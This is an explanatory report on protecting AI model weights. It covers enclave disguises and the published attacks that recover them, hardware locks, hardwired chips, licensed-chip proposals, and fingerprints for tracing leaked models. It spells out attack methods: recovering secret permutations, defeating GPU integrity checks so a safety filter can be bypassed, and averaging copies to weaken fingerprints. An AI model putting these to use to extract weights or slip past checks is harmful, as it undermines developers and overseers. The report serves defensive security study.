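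This is a convincing solution for a company that adapts a public model. If a bank fine-tunes one to detect fraud, the slices contain what the bank wants to protect. But the bank has to adopt the design before training, because TEESlice cannot separate out private information that has already spread through a finished model. It also offers little to a laboratory that trained its own model from scratch, since all the weights are private and none can be given to the GPU. As with any enclave, the machine's owner can still distill the model from its answers.

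### Masks made from reused secrets

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues published an attack that works without a public model. It exploits the way an enclave hides the data it sends to the GPU.

In a permutation lock, different layers use different orders, so the enclave sometimes has to rearrange data between them. If the owner could see the same numbers before and after, they could read off the secret order. The enclave therefore adds a mask *m*, a list of random numbers, to the data *a* before it rearranges them. The GPU multiplies the masked data by the weights, and the enclave subtracts the mask's effect. Leaving out the shuffle, this gives

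(*a* + *m*)*W* − *mW* = *aW*.

This is a one-time pad, a form of encryption that is very secure as long as every mask is random and the enclave never reuses one. But the enclave has to know *mW*, and computing it for a fresh mask requires the same large multiplication that the designer wanted to move to the GPU. As a shortcut, the enclave stores a few secret vectors and their products with *W*. For each new piece of data, it multiplies the stored vectors by fresh random numbers and adds the results to make a mask. It can then combine the stored products in the same way to get *mW*, without multiplying by *W* again.

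Masks made this way differ every time, but they are not independent. Take the simplest case, in which the enclave stores only the vector (1, 2) and multiplies it by a fresh random number *t*. The data (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) become (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *t*, *a*<sub>2</sub> + 2*t*). An attacker who knows the stored vector can double the first number and subtract the second:

2(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *t*) − (*a*<sub>2</sub> + 2*t*) = 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>.

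The random number cancels out, so the mask does not hide this combination. Saini and colleagues used ten stored vectors for data with 14,336 numbers, which leaves 14,326 independent combinations unmasked. The attacker does not need to know the stored vectors in advance, because observing a few more than ten masks is enough to work out how to cancel them. The attacker can then send chosen inputs and work out the secret order.

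The attack recovered the order for one layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer took 25.4 minutes for Llama 3 70B and 100.7 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. These times are for a single processor thread, so an attacker could probably go much faster.

The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34 per cent on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that a paying customer would use, because it did not have to wait for the enclave.

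Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard that used stored vectors, not a commercial product. They argue that the design would need this shortcut to run a large language model at a useful speed. Their measurements on an Intel server support that:

| Llama 3 8B | Fresh masks | Masks from stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Enclave time per layer, per token | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
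| Wait for the first token after a 128-token prompt | 187 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

An enclave could prepare fresh masks while the machine is idle, but each new token would use up one mask per layer. Each mask takes 70 milliseconds to prepare, so eight hours of preparation would cover only about 13,000 tokens. Storing more vectors doesn't solve the problem either, because a 128-megabyte enclave has room for at most 56 per layer and the attack time grows only in proportion to their number. Choosing a random subset of the vectors for each mask also failed, although the attacker then needed more observations.

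The same mistake affects Soter and TSQP in a different way. Their enclaves check the GPU's work by mixing test questions with known answers into the real data. The enclave makes these questions from a small stored set, ten in Soter's case, so the GPU's owner can learn to recognise them. The owner can then answer the test questions correctly and tamper with everything else, perhaps to get around a safety filter. This attack defeated the check but did not recover either scheme's weights.

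### ArrowCloak and its successors

Researchers had already designed ArrowCloak to stop attackers from matching private weights to public ones. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 together with ArrowMatch, an attack that compares the directions of columns as in the example above. ArrowCloak changes those directions. It turns each column *w* into

*pw* + *qv*,

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from column to column and *v* is a secret vector shared by all the columns in the layer. It then shuffles the result. The enclave needs only one small extra multiplication to remove the effect of *v*, and the disguise reduced ArrowMatch almost to the level of an attacker who cannot see the weights.

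But sharing *v* creates much the same weakness as reusing stored vectors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that an attacker can estimate the direction of *v* by analysing all the columns together, then cancel it and match the columns as before. The attack needs the public model and the disguised weights, but no answers from the private model. It recovered 99.92 to 100 per cent of the secret order in six tests. In the three tests on classification models, the copies gave the same answer as the private model on 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs. For BERT-base, a small language model, the whole attack took about 11.5 seconds.

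ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much modern cryptography. To support that claim, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had instead rewritten their own equation to resemble a Learning with Errors problem.

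Using more shared vectors makes the copy worse. With 512 of them, the copy of BERT-base matched the original's answers only 48 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would on a task with two possible answers. But with that many vectors, the enclave would need as much arithmetic to remove the disguise as to do all the protected multiplications itself.

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that many of these disguises are versions of a single formula:

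(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.

Here *S* changes a few individual weights, *L* adds a pattern built from a few shared vectors, *D* rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. They built one attack on the whole formula and tested it on the disguises from NNSplitter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and a fifth design, LoRO, using four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For each design, the copies produced by the attack averaged 90.3 to 90.6 per cent accuracy across all tasks, compared with 91.1 per cent for an attacker with the undisguised weights and 62.5 per cent for one with only the public model. NNSplitter's altered weights made the model useless to someone who copied and ran it without the attack, with an average accuracy of 39.6 per cent, but the attack raised this to 90.5 per cent.

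Changing the secrets regularly is normally good practice in cryptography, but here it can make the weights easier to recover. Each change gives the attacker another version of the same weights, obscured differently, and comparing several versions helps separate the weights from what the enclave added.

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns together, so that no column on the GPU corresponds to a single original one. This reduced the average accuracy of their attack to 62.2 per cent, about the same as with no access to the private weights, and took roughly as much time as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack its designers had in mind, so a developer should wait for independent attempts to break the new design before relying on it.

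A model with no public relative is harder to attack by matching. When Liu and colleagues attacked a disguised GPT-2 model using an independently trained model as the public reference, they recovered only 0.09 per cent of the secret order, and the copy was barely better than guessing. A laboratory that trained its model from scratch would have this advantage as long as it never published an earlier version. It would still have to avoid reusing masks, since the attack by Saini and colleagues needs no reference model. For weights as valuable as these, paying for a confidential GPU is easier to justify than relying on any published disguise.

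## Locking a model to a particular chip

A developer can also try to make the weights depend on the hardware, so that a stolen copy works badly or not at all on any other chip. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). They call a lock soft if the model still runs on other hardware but slowly or inaccurately, and hard if it does no better there than random guessing.

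The researchers assume an attacker who has the locked weights and the architecture but not the authorized hardware, such as a thief who copies a file from a server or someone who finds a leaked model online. They exclude anyone with physical access to the authorized hardware, such as a customer with the model and the right chip. They also warn that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort could get around any of their locks.

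### Soft locks

Engineers often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and some chips have circuits that skip the zeros. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both normally do little harm to a model's accuracy. A soft lock is a way of training the model so that compression ruins it.

The training minimizes

*L*<sub>authorized</sub> + *λ*(*ε* − *L*<sub>unauthorized</sub>)²,

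where each *L* is a loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. The first term rewards good answers from the model in its authorized form. The second is smallest when the compressed form has a loss of *ε*, which the researchers set to 5. On a task with ten possible answers, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of only about 2.3, so the training pushes the compressed model towards being confidently wrong. The number *λ*, here 1, sets the balance between the two aims.

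The results for ResNet18, a small image-recognition model, were:

| Authorized form | Unauthorized form | Accuracy when authorized | Accuracy when unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5% of weights pruned | 89% | 22% |
| Unpruned | 25% of weights pruned | 93% | 10% |
| 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 90% | 25% |
| 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 90% | 28% |
| 8-bit integers | 8-bit floating point | 47% | 41% |

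An unlocked model loses almost no accuracy under the same changes. In the last row, locking failed because the two 8-bit formats were too similar for the training to separate them, and the attempt badly damaged the authorized version.

A soft lock can also work by making a model run more slowly on other chips. If a developer distributes the model in a format that only certain chips handle directly, other chips have to emulate the missing circuits in software. Clifford and colleagues tested this on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and found that emulation roughly halved the speed, both for 8-bit arithmetic and for a version in which 99.5 per cent of the weights were zero.

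These penalties would hinder someone who wants to run a stolen model on a phone, but would hardly affect a thief with a good GPU. All ten AI accelerators in the researchers' comparison support some form of 16-bit floating point, so a model locked to that format would run normally on all but Tesla's, which uses its own variant. Even a stolen model that runs at half speed costs much less than training a new one.

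### Hard locks and hardware fingerprints

A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key derived from the hardware. A program measures some property of the chip, called its fingerprint, and uses the result to decrypt the model while loading it. In tests on ResNet18, the model kept its original accuracy of 95.4 per cent with the right fingerprint and dropped to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with a wrong one.

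The strength of the lock depends on how many fingerprints an attacker would have to try. One proposed fingerprint was the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. This number has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Testing one guess on ResNet18 took 0.3 seconds of processor time, so testing all of them would take a single processor about 3.6 days.

Each guess takes this little time because ordinary encryption makes a wrong key easy to spot. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, while a wrong key produces numbers spread evenly over the whole range. Clifford and colleagues therefore spread the weights evenly before encrypting them and reversed this step after decryption. A wrong key then also produces realistic-looking weights, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. This raised the time per guess to 1.3 seconds and the time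 for the full search to about 16 days. Larger models would take longer, but an attacker can divide the search among many processors.

An attacker may not need to search at all. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, had the same clock fingerprint as the more expensive RTX A6000, so anyone with the cheaper card could unlock a model meant for the A6000. The fingerprint also depends on software. On an H100, it changed between two versions of the programming tools, so a routine update could lock out a paying customer.

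Another candidate method used rounding errors. GPUs differ in the order in which they add numbers and in how they round, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. A series of neural-network layers run on 38 combinations of GPU and software produced 27 different fingerprints. An attacker could rent each common type of GPU, run the same program and try every result, so a fingerprint is easier to guess than a random code of the same length.

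### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives each chip its own key, derived from small manufacturing differences that nobody can control or reproduce. In SRAM, a common kind of on-chip memory, each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny mismatches between its transistors make one value more likely. The pattern across many cells is different on every chip. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier measurements on GPUs that found more than 256 bits of unpredictability, enough to make guessing the key infeasible. A few cells may settle differently each time, so the chip needs error correction to recover exactly the same key.

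*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) proposes using one grid of memory cells both to generate an encryption key and to run the model. The developer sends the chip a challenge, a pattern of voltages, and records the response as the key. The developer then encrypts the weights with this key and sends them with the challenge. The chip applies the challenge again, regenerates the key and decrypts the weights. The paper reports identical responses in repeated trials on the same device. Responses from different devices differed in 47.78 per cent of their bits, close to the ideal of 50.

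A developer using such a scheme has to prepare a separate file for every chip, and a new one whenever a chip breaks. The scheme also has to prevent attackers from working out the key one bit at a time. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes a design with an unpredictable key, in which each bit determined whether to swap certain columns of weights. The attackers guessed each bit separately and kept the guess that made the model slightly more accurate. For a key of *n* bits, this takes a number of tests proportional to *n*, instead of up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>. They recovered 85 per cent of the key within minutes, without touching the chip, and this was enough to restore accuracy to up to 93 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the original.

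### One weight under the right and the wrong key

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, scramble every weight under its own key. A standard procedure expands one master key into all the separate keys, so the device has to store only the master. For a weight *w* and key *k*, the locked value is

*w*′ = *S*[*w* ⊕ *k*].

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two binary numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. *S* is a fixed, public substitution table that replaces each result with another number. The researchers used the table from AES, a widely used encryption standard. To unlock the weight, the device looks up *w*′ in the reverse table and applies ⊕ with *k* again.

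Suppose an 8-bit weight is 37 and its key is 90:

| Step | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 00100101 | 37 |
| Key | 01011010 | 90 |
| Weight ⊕ key | 01111111 | 127 |
| Locked weight, from the AES table | 11010010 | 210 |

The reverse table turns 210 back into 127. Applying the right key, 90, then gives 37. Applying a wrong key, 195, gives 10111100, which is −68 as a signed 8-bit number. One such error might not matter, but a wrong master key changes nearly all the weights. Three small image classifiers, each tested with 100 random wrong keys, did no better than guessing.

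Deep-Lock unlocks the weights for every request. Alam and colleagues contrast this with commercial software that checks a product key once and then leaves the unlocked program in memory. Repeated unlocking took noticeably longer on their largest model, which had only 1.25 million parameters, but they expect dedicated hardware to reduce the delay.

### Reading the weights on an authorized chip

Suppose a bank buys a GPU and a model locked to it. When the bank starts the model, the GPU produces the right fingerprint and the software decrypts the weights into memory. An administrator can then copy the weights from memory to a disk without breaking the encryption. The copy is in plaintext, so it runs on any suitable machine without the fingerprint.

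Deep-Lock leaves the weights exposed for less time, but the processor still has to compute with the real values. Deep-Lock stores the master key in a security chip and assumes that an attacker cannot extract it. However, an administrator who can watch the decryption can get the unlocked weights without the master key. The design by Singh and colleagues writes the decrypted weights back into the chip's memory grid, so its security depends on whether the owner can read that grid.

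In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) assume a stronger attacker, one who can read a device's memory at any time. Their method, EdgePro, trains a model to work only when the software sets a few randomly chosen neurons (the units that pass numbers between layers) to secret values. Only these secrets need encryption, which makes the method fast. But the values are the same for every input, so an attacker who compared the device's memory during several authorized requests could probably spot the neurons that never changed, then set them the same way on another machine.

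A hardware lock protects the weights from an outsider who gets only the file, but adds little protection against a customer who owns the machine. An enclave with attested key release tries to hide the decrypted weights from the owner as well. *Tessera* (2026) describes a similar approach for accelerators in small devices. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and hardware decrypts them on the way to the accelerator. The encryption does not yet detect tampering, so someone with access to the memory could alter the weights without reading them. Tessera is also a reference design, and its resistance to attacks that measure power use can't be evaluated until there is a physical prototype.

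*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a more ambitious approach, the "secure weight module", as something to develop. Like the sealed device RAND proposed for its highest security level, the module would not let an authorized user inspect its memory.

### Retraining a locked model

An attacker without the authorized chip may try to remove the lock by retraining the model. Clifford and colleagues tested this by retraining soft-locked ResNet models on image data. Models locked against 50 per cent pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data. Models locked against 5 or 25 per cent pruning improved but did not reach the accuracy of an unlocked model in the same compressed form. For BERT, removing the lock took about as much training as adapting a pruned model to the task.

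Some locks took much less effort to break. Adding random noise to the weights, without any training, restored much of the accuracy in some settings and almost none in others. A developer would have to test its particular lock against noise before relying on it.

Deep-Lock seems to resist retraining better than HPNN, an earlier scheme that builds the key into the training. Alam and colleagues gave the attacker 10 per cent of the original training data, and retraining the models locked with Deep-Lock never raised their accuracy above guessing. In their comparison, the same attack restored an HPNN model to 82.43 per cent accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53 per cent on a set of everyday objects and animals.

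This comparison probably overstates the benefit. With 10 per cent of these datasets, an attacker could discard the scrambled weights and train a new network from scratch, which should do far better than guessing. Deep-Lock's result shows that its scrambled weights are a very poor starting point for training, while HPNN's reflects some mixture of what the weights revealed and what the attacker could have learned from the data alone. The distinction matters more for a large language model, because a thief wants to avoid the expense of training a replacement from scratch. None of these retraining tests used a model anywhere near that size.

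### Weights built into the chip

Taalas, a chip company founded in Toronto, permanently wires Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip, so there is no separate weights file. Its chief executive, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the best alternatives, and that it uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

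Taalas built the chip for speed, and the weights of Llama 3.1 are public. But a secret model built into a chip this way would be difficult to steal over a network. If the chip had no test mode for reading out its contents, there would be no file to download and no decryption key to intercept. The customer also could not alter the weights.

The developer couldn't alter them either. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that HC1 can run only this one model, which dates from 2024. It accepts fine-tuning with LoRA, so a developer could correct some faults, but larger changes require a new chip. Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, but the developer would still have to replace every chip it had delivered.

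The size of the model is another limit. HC1 stores its weights in 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which Bajic admits reduces the quality of the answers. CBINEWS reports that its successor, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips, and all of them would be obsolete when the next version of the model came out.

Building the weights into the chip also means the developer cannot revoke access by withholding a key. A hardwired model needs only electricity to run, so a customer whose licence has ended, or a thief who has taken the chip, can still use it unless the designer adds a separate lock.

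Weights built into a chip are still physical structures that someone could photograph, so *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) overstates the protection when it calls the resulting combination of model and hardware inseparable. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) describes how someone would read the weights from an open-source design that builds models into chips. Every memory cell has the same transistor, and a small metal connection sets the weight to −1, 0 or 1 by joining the transistor to one of two wires or to neither. An attacker would have to strip the chip down to that layer, image the connections and convert them back into numbers.

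No one has published a measurement of how much work it would take to extract a full language model this way. HC1 holds eight billion parameters in very fine structures, so the task would need specialist equipment and a lot of automated image analysis. A state laboratory might well manage it. All chips of the same version contain the same weights, so the laboratory would need to succeed only once and could destroy several chips while practising.

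The weights may be easier to steal at the factory. Chipmakers print circuits through patterned plates called masks, and Pai points out that whoever has the full set of masks has the model. He suggests having one factory make the standard layers and another add the layer with the weights, or dividing the weights among several masks. Neither idea has been demonstrated.

### Chips that run only licensed models

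Ordinary chips will run any unencrypted copy of a model, so some proposals for governing AI would instead lock chips to approved models. A manufacturer would build a licensing authority's public key into every accelerator. The authority would sign a hash of each approved model, and the accelerator would check the signature before running the model. A stolen model might still carry a valid signature, so the licence would also have to name the chips or customers allowed to use it.

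NVIDIA's GPUs already check signatures on their own firmware, so the cryptography is familiar. Recognizing a model is harder, because a GPU receives arrays of numbers and instructions to multiply them, which can look much like a scientific simulation. If the GPU accepted unsigned programs, a thief could load the weights as ordinary data. The chip would therefore have to run only approved programs, each of which checked the weights it loaded. This is feasible for a device that only does inference, but it would make a GPU much less useful to researchers.

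The authority would need a list of permitted models rather than banned ones. A ban list would be less intrusive, but changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so users could easily get around it. With a permitted list, anyone who fine-tuned a model would need a new signature, and the authority would control which models people could run on their own machines. Anyone who stole its signing key could approve any model.

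No commercial AI accelerator is known to enforce such a rule, so all existing hardware would initially be unrestricted. Manufacturers might add a check to some chips through a firmware update, but owners could decline to install it. If every new chip enforced the rule and total computing capacity doubled each year, the unrestricted share of capacity would fall to a half after one year and an eighth after three, even if nobody retired an old chip.

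However, the amount of unrestricted hardware would stay the same, and running one stolen model takes little of it. Eight existing B200 GPUs can hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. According to heise online, a compressed Llama 3.1 8B runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Licensed chips could eventually make it hard to serve a stolen model to millions of people, but for many years they would not stop a small group from using one privately.

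## Fingerprints that trace a leaked copy

Once a plaintext copy of a model is running on someone else's machine, the owner has no technical way to stop it, but may still be able to prove where it came from. People have already identified several leaked or relabelled models, mostly from clues that nobody had planted.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It performed unusually well, and its prompt format, the layout for requests to the model, matched the one used by the French company Mistral. This was only a hint, because anyone can copy a format. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had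 leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. The article does not say whether Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer.

Stronger technical evidence emerged against Llama3-V, an image-reading model from a 2024 Stanford University project. A team at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest suspected that it was a copy of their own MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The Tsinghua team had trained its model on unpublished scans of ancient bamboo slips. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes a team member, Liu Zhiyuan, as saying that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same errors. Shared errors are better evidence than shared ability, because there are many ways to misread a character. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the two models'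 weights differed only by what looked like a little random noise. Two members of the Stanford team apologized and withdrew the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

Sometimes a model can be identified by a label that someone forgot to remove. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer intercepted the program's network traffic and found the model's name in plain text. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Moonshot's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), called the use part of an authorized commercial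 partnership, so this was not a theft.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the group found a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights, and also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, but not necessarily weights. Huawei denied the charge and said it had trained the model independently (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025), and the dispute remains unsettled.

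### Planted and intrinsic fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, which provides better evidence than clues found by chance. The developer fine-tunes the model to give secret answers to secret prompts, and later tries those prompts on a suspected copy.

Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme of this kind, uses messages such as "Decrypt this message", followed by a secret string and a hint that the message is a fingerprint. The model learns to reply with a particular "decryption". The developer also trains it to answer random strings by saying that the message is random, so that other strings do not trigger the fingerprint. Chain & Hash uses unusual but natural questions, each with an unrelated word as its answer. The developer writes a list of questions and a list of possible answers, but a cryptographic hash of the lists, rather than the developer,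 determines which answer goes with each question. This makes it harder to invent a fingerprint afterwards.

An intrinsic fingerprint uses features that the model already has. ProFLingo searches for a jumbled string of characters that makes one particular model give a wrong answer, for example that the sun rises in the north. Other schemes compare the models' weights. A direct comparison is easy to defeat because someone can shuffle a model's weights without changing its answers, as the permutation locks showed.

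*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring properties that shuffling doesn't change. It uses singular values, which describe how strongly a table of numbers stretches space in different directions. A table with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the rows leaves these values the same.

SELF takes two tables of weights, *Q* and *K*, from the part of each layer that decides which earlier words the model should attend to. Suppose a thief shuffles the rows of both with *P*, then mixes the columns of *Q* with a table *C* and those of *K* with a second table that cancels the effect of *C*. All the individual weights may change, but the product of the two tables becomes

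*P*(*QK*<sup>T</sup>)*P*<sup>T</sup>,

where T means swapping rows and columns. *C* has disappeared, and *P* only reorders the product, so its singular values stay the same. SELF records the 256 largest singular values in each of the first eight layers, along with 256 related numbers called eigenvalues, which makes 4,096 numbers per model. It then adds up the differences between two models' numbers and treats a total below 24 as a sign of common origin.

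| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Copy quantized to 4 bits | 0.016 |
| Meta's chat version | 0.82 |
| CodeLlama, trained on 500 billion further tokens | 12.7 |
| A version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 23.3 |
| Mistral 7B, unrelated | 34.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B, unrelated | 102.6 |

In a larger test with 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6 per cent of the pairs correctly. This figure is slightly optimistic because its designers chose the threshold of 24 for its accuracy on that same test, though any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99 per cent. SELF missed a merged model that contained only a little of the original.

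SELF would also be a poor way to catch distillation. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the answers of its R1 model. SELF correctly matched them to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights DeepSeek had started from, but it did not identify R1 as the source of the answers. If someone trained a model from scratch on a stolen model's answers, there would be no matching weights for SELF to find.

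### What the owner needs to see

The choice of fingerprint depends on how much of the suspect model the owner can examine.

| Scheme | Kind | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Planted | Chat | Secret "decryptions" |
| Chain & Hash | Planted | Chat | Secret words in reply to unusual questions |
| ProFLingo | Intrinsic | Chat | Particular wrong answers to jumbled prompts |
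| EverTracer | Planted | Token probabilities | Unusually high probabilities for secret texts |
| SELF | Intrinsic | Weights | Similar singular values and eigenvalues |

Chat access is the easiest to get, because anyone can usually open an account with a service that sells access to a stolen model. The owner can inspect the weights if the thief posts them publicly, as in the Mistral case, but otherwise needs cooperation or a court order.

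In *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles, and trains a separate reference model on similar ones. A model tends to give a text it has memorized a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. The owner measures this gap in the suspect model and subtracts the gap in the reference model, which corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. The prompts and answers look normal. But the owner needs the probability of each token, and whoever runs the stolen model can stop publishing those probabilities.

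### The odds of an innocent match

A matching answer is only good evidence if an innocent model would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a fingerprint has *n* questions, and an unrelated model gives the secret answer to any one of them with probability *p*. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least *k* matches is

Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>,

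where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions from *n*. The table gives the results for ten questions. In the middle column, a hash picks each answer from a list of 256 words and an innocent model is no more likely to say that word than any other on the list. In the last column, the answers are easier to guess.

| Matches out of ten | *p* = 1/256 | *p* = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.8% | 65% |
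| At least 2 | 1 in 1,500 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 1 in 143,000 | 7% |
| At least 5 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 1 in 600 |

Five matches are therefore overwhelming evidence in one case but only suggestive in the other. One example fingerprint from FPEdit, a scheme that edits short associations into a model, pairs "ML CONFERENCE" with "NeurIPS", the name of a leading machine learning conference. Many unrelated models might make the same connection. Before accusing anyone, an owner should estimate *p* by asking many unrelated models the same questions.

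The owner also needs many questions, because every question it asks appears in the suspect's logs. Other thieves can also block any questions that the owner reveals in court or in public.

### Tracing the customer who leaked

If every customer's copy has a different fingerprint, the answers can also show which copy leaked. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, a hospital and an insurer, and plants a different set of ten questions and secret answers in each copy. If a leaked model gives nine of the hospital's secret answers and none of the others, it is almost certainly the hospital's copy.

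A developer with more customers needs stronger evidence, because each additional customer is another who could match by chance. If it has 1,000 customers and accepts two matches out of ten as proof, it should expect to implicate about 0.7 innocent customers per investigation, even with *p* at 1/256. If it requires five matches, the chance of implicating any innocent customer falls to about 1 in 4.4 million.

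Fine-tuning a separate copy for every customer takes a lot of computation. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repeated fine-tuning by training a second network to produce the fingerprints. The developer types in a description containing the secret prompt and the desired answer, such as a customer's ID, and the network generates a small set of changes to add to the model's weights.

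A fingerprint identifies a copy but not the person who took it. The leak may come from a dishonest employee, as in the Mistral case, or from an intruder. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that in October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and gained access to some customers' incomplete model weights. If a licensed model leaked this way, its fingerprint would point to the customer, although the thief had taken it from the hosting company. A copy with missing layers can't be tested with secret questions, but SELF could still work if the first eight layers were intact.

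Customers can also work together to hide the source. Let *W* be the weights that all copies share, and *A* and *B* the changes that plant two customers' fingerprints. By subtracting one copy from the other, the customers get

(*W* + *A*) − (*W* + *B*) = *A* − *B*,

which shows them where the copies differ. If they average the two copies, they get

*W* + (*A* + *B*)/2,

a working model with both fingerprints at half strength. It might answer neither list of questions, or some from both. Averaging more copies weakens each fingerprint further.

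Xu and colleagues merged a fingerprinted Mistral model with an ordinary one. Chain & Hash's signal was much weaker even when the fingerprinted model made up 70 per cent of the mixture, while EverTracer still worked at 10 per cent. They did not test whether EverTracer could tell customers apart if several of them merged their copies.

A developer could make collusion harder by giving customers overlapping sets of keys. If the bank and the hospital share a key that the insurer does not have, they can't find it by comparing their copies, because both copies respond to it the same way. A leaked model that responds to that key points to the bank, the hospital, or both. With many customers, a developer could assign keys at random and look for the group whose keys best match those the leaked model still responds to, although it would need more keys to identify each culprit confidently.

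### How to accuse an innocent developer

An accuser can fabricate some kinds of evidence without altering the other model. Chen and colleagues warn that anyone with access to a model can search for prompts that make it behave distinctively, then present them as a fingerprint. The search that ProFLingo uses to protect an owner could therefore also support a false claim to someone else's model.

A dishonest accuser can sometimes make unrelated models look alike even when a scheme compares their weights. HuRef, an earlier scheme, compares models after combining their weights with a chosen input. Zhang and colleagues used a search program to find an input that made two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, look alike. After 100 rounds, their similarity rose from 28 to 95 per cent. REEF, which compares the numbers inside two models as they process the same texts, gave misleading results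 without any such search. Its similarity scores for Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models were 0.19 to 0.24 on one collection of texts and 0.59 to 0.68 on another, so an accuser could report only the higher scores. SELF avoids both problems because it uses no inputs.

Chain & Hash makes fabrication harder because the accuser cannot choose the answers. But an accuser could record another model's replies and then keep changing the list of questions until the hash picked several of the same words. Getting five matches out of ten would take about 4.4 billion attempts on average, which a computer making ten million attempts per second could finish in under eight minutes. Getting all ten would take billions of years at that speed. A result that is too unlikely to be a coincidence may therefore still be easy to fake. The developer can guard against this simply by depositing a hash of its questions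 and answers with an independent party before releasing the model, so it can later prove that it didn't write them to fit the suspect.

Customers need protection from the developer too. A developer that knows a customer's secret questions could plant them in another copy, leak it and blame the customer. An independent party could generate the fingerprints and keep the keys, but the customer would have to trust that party instead.

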